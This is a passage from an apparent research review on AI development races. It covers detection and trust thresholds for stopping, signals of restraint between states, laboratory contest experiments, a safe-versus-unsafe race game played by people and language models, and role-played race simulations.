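Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival follows sooner. It also makes waiting for proof more attractive, because the proof arrives sooner and the firm runs less risk in the meantime. As detection improves, a firm therefore needs lower odds that its rival is rational to stop first, but higher odds to stop together.

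| Detection rate | Odds needed to stop together | Odds needed to stop first | Two rational firms with odds of 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.074 | 0.431 | May stop together |
| 0.5 | 0.096 | 0.211 | Never stop |
| 1 | 0.139 | 0.124 | Never stop |
| 2 | 0.227 | 0.086 | One may stop first |

With odds of 0.09, stopping together becomes impossible when the detection rate passes about 0.43, and stopping first becomes worthwhile at about 1.79. If time is in years, the average detection delay has to fall from 28 months to less than 7 before better monitoring makes up for the harm it has done. At a detection rate of 2, under the formula, two rational firms can still race forever up to 90 percent of the time. Even instant detection lowers this limit only to 30 percent.

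Better detection first prevents firms from stopping and later lets them stop again, but only if the probability that a rival is rational falls in a narrow range. This range is about 7 to 12 percent with the paper's parameters and about 57 to 70 percent with λ = 0.6 and r = 0.3. Firms with more trust than this never lose the ability to stop, and better detection only helps them. Monitoring is therefore a poor substitute for trust mainly when trust is just high enough for a joint stop.

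### Signals of restraint

If doubt about motives causes a race, a developer with good intentions would want to prove them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could do this if rivals feared that powerful AI would give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning lasting dominance over every other country. A rival that expected to lose its sovereignty might attack before that happened.

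Their model has four steps:

1. Chance makes the leading state either restrained or aggressive. Only that state learns which, but both sides know the odds.
2. The leading state chooses a signal of size m.
3. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. An attack ends the game and costs each side w.
4. If there was no attack, the leading state gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. An aggressive state gains V from doing so, and a restrained one gains nothing. The rival loses more than w.

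Cheap talk can't help in this model, although it could in Baliga and Sjöström's model of an arms race. Their middle group says "Hawk" because it cares about matching the rival's action. In this model only one side speaks, and all it wants from the rival is not to be attacked, so both of its types would claim to be restrained.

A costly signal also fails to distinguish a restrained state from an aggressive one if the state pays the cost whatever it does later. Suppose avoiding an attack is worth w = 5 and exploiting an advantage is worth V = 20. A restrained state would pay up to 5 to avoid an attack. An aggressive state would pay up to 25, because it would also get to exploit its advantage. Any cost high enough to deter an aggressive state would therefore deter a restrained one too. This holds for both sunk costs, which the state pays immediately, and instalment costs, which it pays over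 time.

A cost that depends on later behaviour can work as a signal. Patell and Guest discuss two kinds. A state ties its hands if it incurs m only when it breaks its promise, for example through damage to its reputation. A reducible cost is one that the state incurs in advance and recovers if it keeps its promise. For instance, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country that would seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

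| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Can it restrain an aggressive state? | Can it separate the types? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Immediately, whatever happens | No | No |
| Instalment | Later, whether or not it exploits its advantage | No | No |
| Tied hands | Only if it exploits its advantage | Yes, if m is at least V | Only in a special case |
| Reducible | In advance, with a refund for restraint | Yes, if m is at least V | Only in the same special case |

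When the penalty m is at least 20, neither type exploits its advantage, so the rival has no reason to attack either one. The rival doesn't need to know which type it faces, and it can't learn this from the signal because both types send the same one.

For the signal to separate the types, an aggressive state must prefer being attacked to sending it. This happens only if the state also suffers a loss from leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears that the rival will catch up. That loss must be at least w, and m must be at least V + w, which is 25 in the example. Preferring war to signaling is strange, and the result is worse for peace than when both types signal, because the rival attacks every time it faces an aggressive state.

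A penalty of V may also be impossible to arrange. The gain from dominating the world could be enormous, and the same AI that made it possible could make sums that are large today trivial. Patell and Guest add that voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, that foreign governments might no longer be able to, and that a dominant state might take its deposit back by force. They also consider making exploitation physically impossible, for instance with AI systems that refuse to help with it. A rival would then need proof that there were no secret systems besides these.

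Motives can also change between the promise and the moment of power. If a restrained state turns aggressive with probability s, and being exploited costs the rival L, the rival holds off only if

s ≤ w/L.

If exploitation is 20 times as bad as war, the rival will tolerate at most a 5 percent chance that the state turns aggressive. Patell and Guest present this risk as a way for tied hands to fail. But a penalty of at least V already restrains an aggressive state, so it would also restrain a newly aggressive one. The problem arises if the new leaders would gain more than V, or if the rival was relying on the state's good character rather than a penalty.

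Doubt can also favour peace, because the rival has to believe several things before an attack makes sense. Suppose exploitation is five times as bad as war, so the rival attacks only if it puts the chance of exploitation above 20 percent. If it sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then exploit that advantage, the combined chance is 15 percent and the rival waits. Patell and Guest consider this kind of uncertainty more realistic than a guaranteed advantage. Modest signals might then be enough, since they would only have to keep the rival's estimate below the level that would trigger an attack.

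## Tests with people and AI models

The models above derive behaviour from payoffs by assuming that developers play best responses. Economists can test that assumption in a laboratory, where they set the payoffs and pay participants according to their results.

### Contests in which players move in turn

For *Contests with sequential moves*, Nelson and Ryvkin (2024) recruited 333 students at Florida State University to play Tullock contests in groups of three. In each of 25 rounds, every player received 240 points and could spend any number of them on a chance to win another 240. The four treatments covered every possible order of moves, and later movers saw what earlier ones had spent.

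Total spending fell as the number of stages increased. In theory, it should rise, and an early mover should spend heavily to make the others cut back.

| Order of moves | Predicted total | Observed total, all rounds | Observed total, last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three at once | 160 | 255 | 240 |
| One, then two | 180 | 231 | 210 |
| Two, then one | 180 | 220 | 197 |
| One at a time | 189 | 206 | 182 |

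Most differences between pairs of treatments are too small to be conclusive, but the downward trend across all four treatments is statistically significant in the later rounds.

The prediction failed because later movers did not give way. Nelson and Ryvkin fitted curves with a linear and a squared term to the later movers' responses in the first 20 rounds. When two players moved first and spent an average of m each, the curve for the third player was

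spending = 67.6 + 0.249m − 0.0020m².

The fitted curve rose until m was about 62 and then fell. When players moved one at a time, the second and third players' responses to the first peaked at about 72 and 83. When one player moved before the other two, the fitted curve rose throughout.

The next table compares the third player's fitted curve with two theoretical curves. When all players moved at once, they overspent as if winning were worth 120 points more than the prize, so the third column adds 120 points to the prize.

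| Average spending of the first two | Best response | Best response if winning is worth 120 more | Fitted response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49 | 65 | 70 |
| 30 | 60 | 87 | 73 |
| 60 | 50 | 88 | 75 |
| 90 | 28 | 75 | 74 |
| 120 | 0 | 54 | 69 |

The fitted curve has the predicted shape but is almost flat. Four of the five squared terms in the fitted curves are negative, but only one of those four differs significantly from zero, even at the lenient 10 percent level. No curve explains more than 2.5 percent of the variation in spending. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that responses rise and then fall, and better evidence that people keep competing when, in theory, they should give up.

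First movers seem to have learned this. In the last five rounds they spent 80, 68 and 60 in the three sequential treatments. Given the fitted responses and the extra value of winning, their most profitable choices would have been about 72, 83 and 68.

### Matching the rival

*Behavior in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Waligora, 2016) reports experiments, conducted with Bettina Rockenbach, in which a rising straight line described responses well. The 292 participants, students in Cologne, each played 20 rounds with the same partner. Partners chose at the same time, and each also earned money for correctly guessing what the other would spend.

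With a prize of 20 and equal costs, each player spends 5 in equilibrium, but players in the experiment spent 6.5 on average. They mostly spent whatever they expected their rival to spend, even though a player who expects a rival to spend 10, for example, should spend only about 4. Giving players a calculator that identified the best response didn't change this. In a related experiment, direct hints raised the share of best responses, but only to about 20 percent.

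About 44 percent of guesses exactly equalled the partner's previous spending, and 69 percent were within one point of it. This supports one assumption behind the contest cycles described earlier, that each developer expects its rival to repeat the rival's last effort. But players who match each other would not produce those cycles. If each exactly copies the other's last effort, unequal efforts swap every round and equal efforts persist at any level. Such copying is a linear best response with a slope of 1, at which the linear model no longer has a unique equilibrium.

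The two experiments may disagree less than they seem to, since Nelson and Ryvkin's squared terms are so imprecise. Their design was also more likely to reveal a fall in the response, because the best response to two rivals peaks when they spend an average of 30 each, and the first two movers spent far more than that. In Waligora's pairs, average spending was close to the peak, where theory predicts almost no response to small changes in a rival's spending.

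Fixed partners could also create a rising line even if players respond little from round to round. If some pairs settle into high spending and others into low spending, high guesses will go with high spending. Nelson and Ryvkin reshuffled their groups every round, which weakens this effect. But Waligora and Rockenbach found that changing partners made players no more willing to play best responses, so fixed partners probably don't explain why people spend too much.

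Waligora favors a desire to win as the explanation. When costs differed, low-cost players spent more than they expected their rivals to spend, even though matching that amount would already have given them better odds. High-cost players became more likely to drop out as the cost difference grew, which agrees with the theory that a large disadvantage discourages effort.

In *Strategic Thinking in Contests*, Bruner, Cox and colleagues (2019) looked for motives in the messages 188 students wrote to a teammate when proposing a joint bid. Students bid more if their messages emphasised winning or if they expected high bids from their opponents. But they stated these expectations after bidding, so some may have adjusted them to justify their bids.

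Even these simple contests involve incomplete information, because players know the size of the prize but not how much their rivals enjoy winning.

### A race between safe and unsafe development

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested behaviour in a game closer to AI development. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, each company chose either Safe development, which moved it forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved it forward 1.5 steps.

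The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, for an expected length of nine. The company in front won 100 points, or each received 50 if they were level. Unsafe also paid more in every round:

| Own choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A loser faced no such risk, so choosing Unsafe did not reduce the earnings of a player who was going to lose anyway.

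Because any lead wins the whole prize, this game has the same kind of jump as the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who also always chooses Safe gets 59 points. Choosing Unsafe just once wins the race and averages about 99 points, even at the highest risk level. Choosing Unsafe every round averages only 12 points at that level.

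Fernández Domingos and Han expected people to choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. They also built a model in which players copy strategies that earn more. Players in the model always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, or start with one of the two and then copy their rival's last move. The table shows what this model predicts when copying is reliable, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026). The figures for people come from 338 participants and exclude the first round.

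| Maximum risk | Predicted Unsafe choices | Unsafe choices by people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 56.4% |

People did not respond to the change from 60 to 90 percent, where the model predicts an almost complete reversal. They chose Unsafe somewhat more often at 10 percent, a treatment that Fernández Domingos and Han added later. The model fits better if copying is unreliable. At the best-fitting setting, when a player meets someone who earns 50 points more, the player copies that person's strategy only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if earnings didn't matter.

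Participants' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices either. The best predictor was the rival's previous move. In a regression that also included race position, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen it. This pattern resembles the matching in Waligora's contests, but Fernández Domingos and Han looked for it only after their planned tests had failed.

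The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed regression, players who had just chosen Safe were less likely to choose Unsafe the further ahead they were. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, so a larger lead is associated with a higher chance of choosing Unsafe again. Players who often choose Unsafe also tend to get ahead, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a lead from the effect of players' existing habits.

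The two players could see each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk throughout, and a setback harmed only the winner. The experiment therefore cannot test whether ignorance of a rival's capability makes a race safer, or how people act when a disaster would hurt everyone.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues had seven language models play this game, each against itself. They compared 60 individual records of play from each model with 340 from people. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

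The models also responded differently to risk. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 12 to 15 percent of the time at all three risk levels, while Gemini-3-Flash's rate fell from 100 percent at the lowest level to 54 percent at the highest. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always at the lowest level and almost never at the highest, which is closer to the theoretical prediction than to what people did.

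Pham and colleagues then used a clustering algorithm, which groups similar records, and found eleven common patterns in the sequences of moves and positions. People followed all eleven. Claude Opus 5 followed only two, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people, at 54 percent, but about half of its records fitted no common pattern.

A simulation that replaces people with a language model can match their average behaviour and still give a wrong estimate of the danger. Suppose a race is dangerous if both developers choose Unsafe in every round, and safe otherwise. If half of all developers always choose Unsafe and the rest never do, random pairing makes a quarter of races dangerous. If every developer chooses Unsafe in half of its rounds, no races are dangerous, although the average rate of Unsafe choices is the same.

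Using copies of one model for every player in a simulation also removes most of the variety in player types. This matters most for studying incomplete information, because a player's uncertainty about a rival depends on how much rivals could differ. Using several models would add variety, but it might not match the variety among people or companies.

The wording of the instructions can also determine much of the result. Telling an AI model to act as a risk-seeking rather than a cautious executive raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. By contrast, people's measured attitudes to risk were almost unrelated to how they played.

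A sensible-looking move also does not show that a model has understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested only one model's comprehension in detail, that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent about how a move changes the state of the race and 17 percent about expected payoffs. Stronger models may do much better, and researchers can check this before they interpret a simulation. Passing such a test would not make a model's choices representative of people's.

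### Role-played races with hidden progress

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened when players could hide their progress in 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game. Teams represent the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn, they choose their research and policies and can keep either secret.

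Players who couldn't see their rivals' progress often tried to steal it, and the success of secret research often depended on hacking or on stopping hackers. Some teams discovered late in the game that a rival had stolen the work they were relying on for their lead. Most of the models of hidden progress described earlier leave out espionage, because they fix what developers can learn or let them learn only from a rival's announcements.

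Secrecy also undermined agreements. In the few sessions where teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, at least one team usually broke the agreement in secret. This fits the RAND result that the threat of a mutual race works only if countries can detect a breach.

The companies almost always raced, even when all research was public. Immediate safety concerns never led a team to delay deploying the most advanced AI, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

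These sessions can suggest actions that a model has left out, but they cannot show how common those actions would be in an actual race. The evidence consists of the recollections of three people who helped design the game, ran the sessions and wrote the paper. Only 17 of the 43 sessions had completed record forms. The same three people also judged whether many actions succeeded, and dice decided some outcomes. Many participants already worked in AI development or governance, or were training to do so.

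By design, companies in the game raced ahead unless governments acted early, so governments' struggle to keep up is not an independent finding. Teams also chose what to hide, and there were no matched games without secrecy for comparison. The sessions therefore cannot show whether secrecy made anyone race faster or take more risks.

### Response curves of firms and states

None of these studies measures how real firms or states change their effort when a rival does. The Florida students earned about $21 each, and the online participants could earn a bonus of up to £5. AI developers make much larger decisions through boards, budgets and governments, and often cannot reverse them quickly. Organisations may also respond differently from individuals. Bruner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which two-person teams bid less than individuals, and with less variation.

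Waligora notes that records of real contests are scarce, partly because activities such as lobbying and bribery are secretive. Better spending data alone would not be enough, because the same data can fit very different slopes when nobody knows what the players knew, a problem Bergemann and Morris identified.

To estimate a response curve, a researcher would need an event that changed one developer's effort without directly affecting its rival, such as a fire at one company's data centre. They would also need to know when the rival learned of the change and what it expected to happen next. Each event would show the response at only one point on the curve, so testing whether the curve rises and then falls would take several events, some with the rival close behind and some with it far behind.
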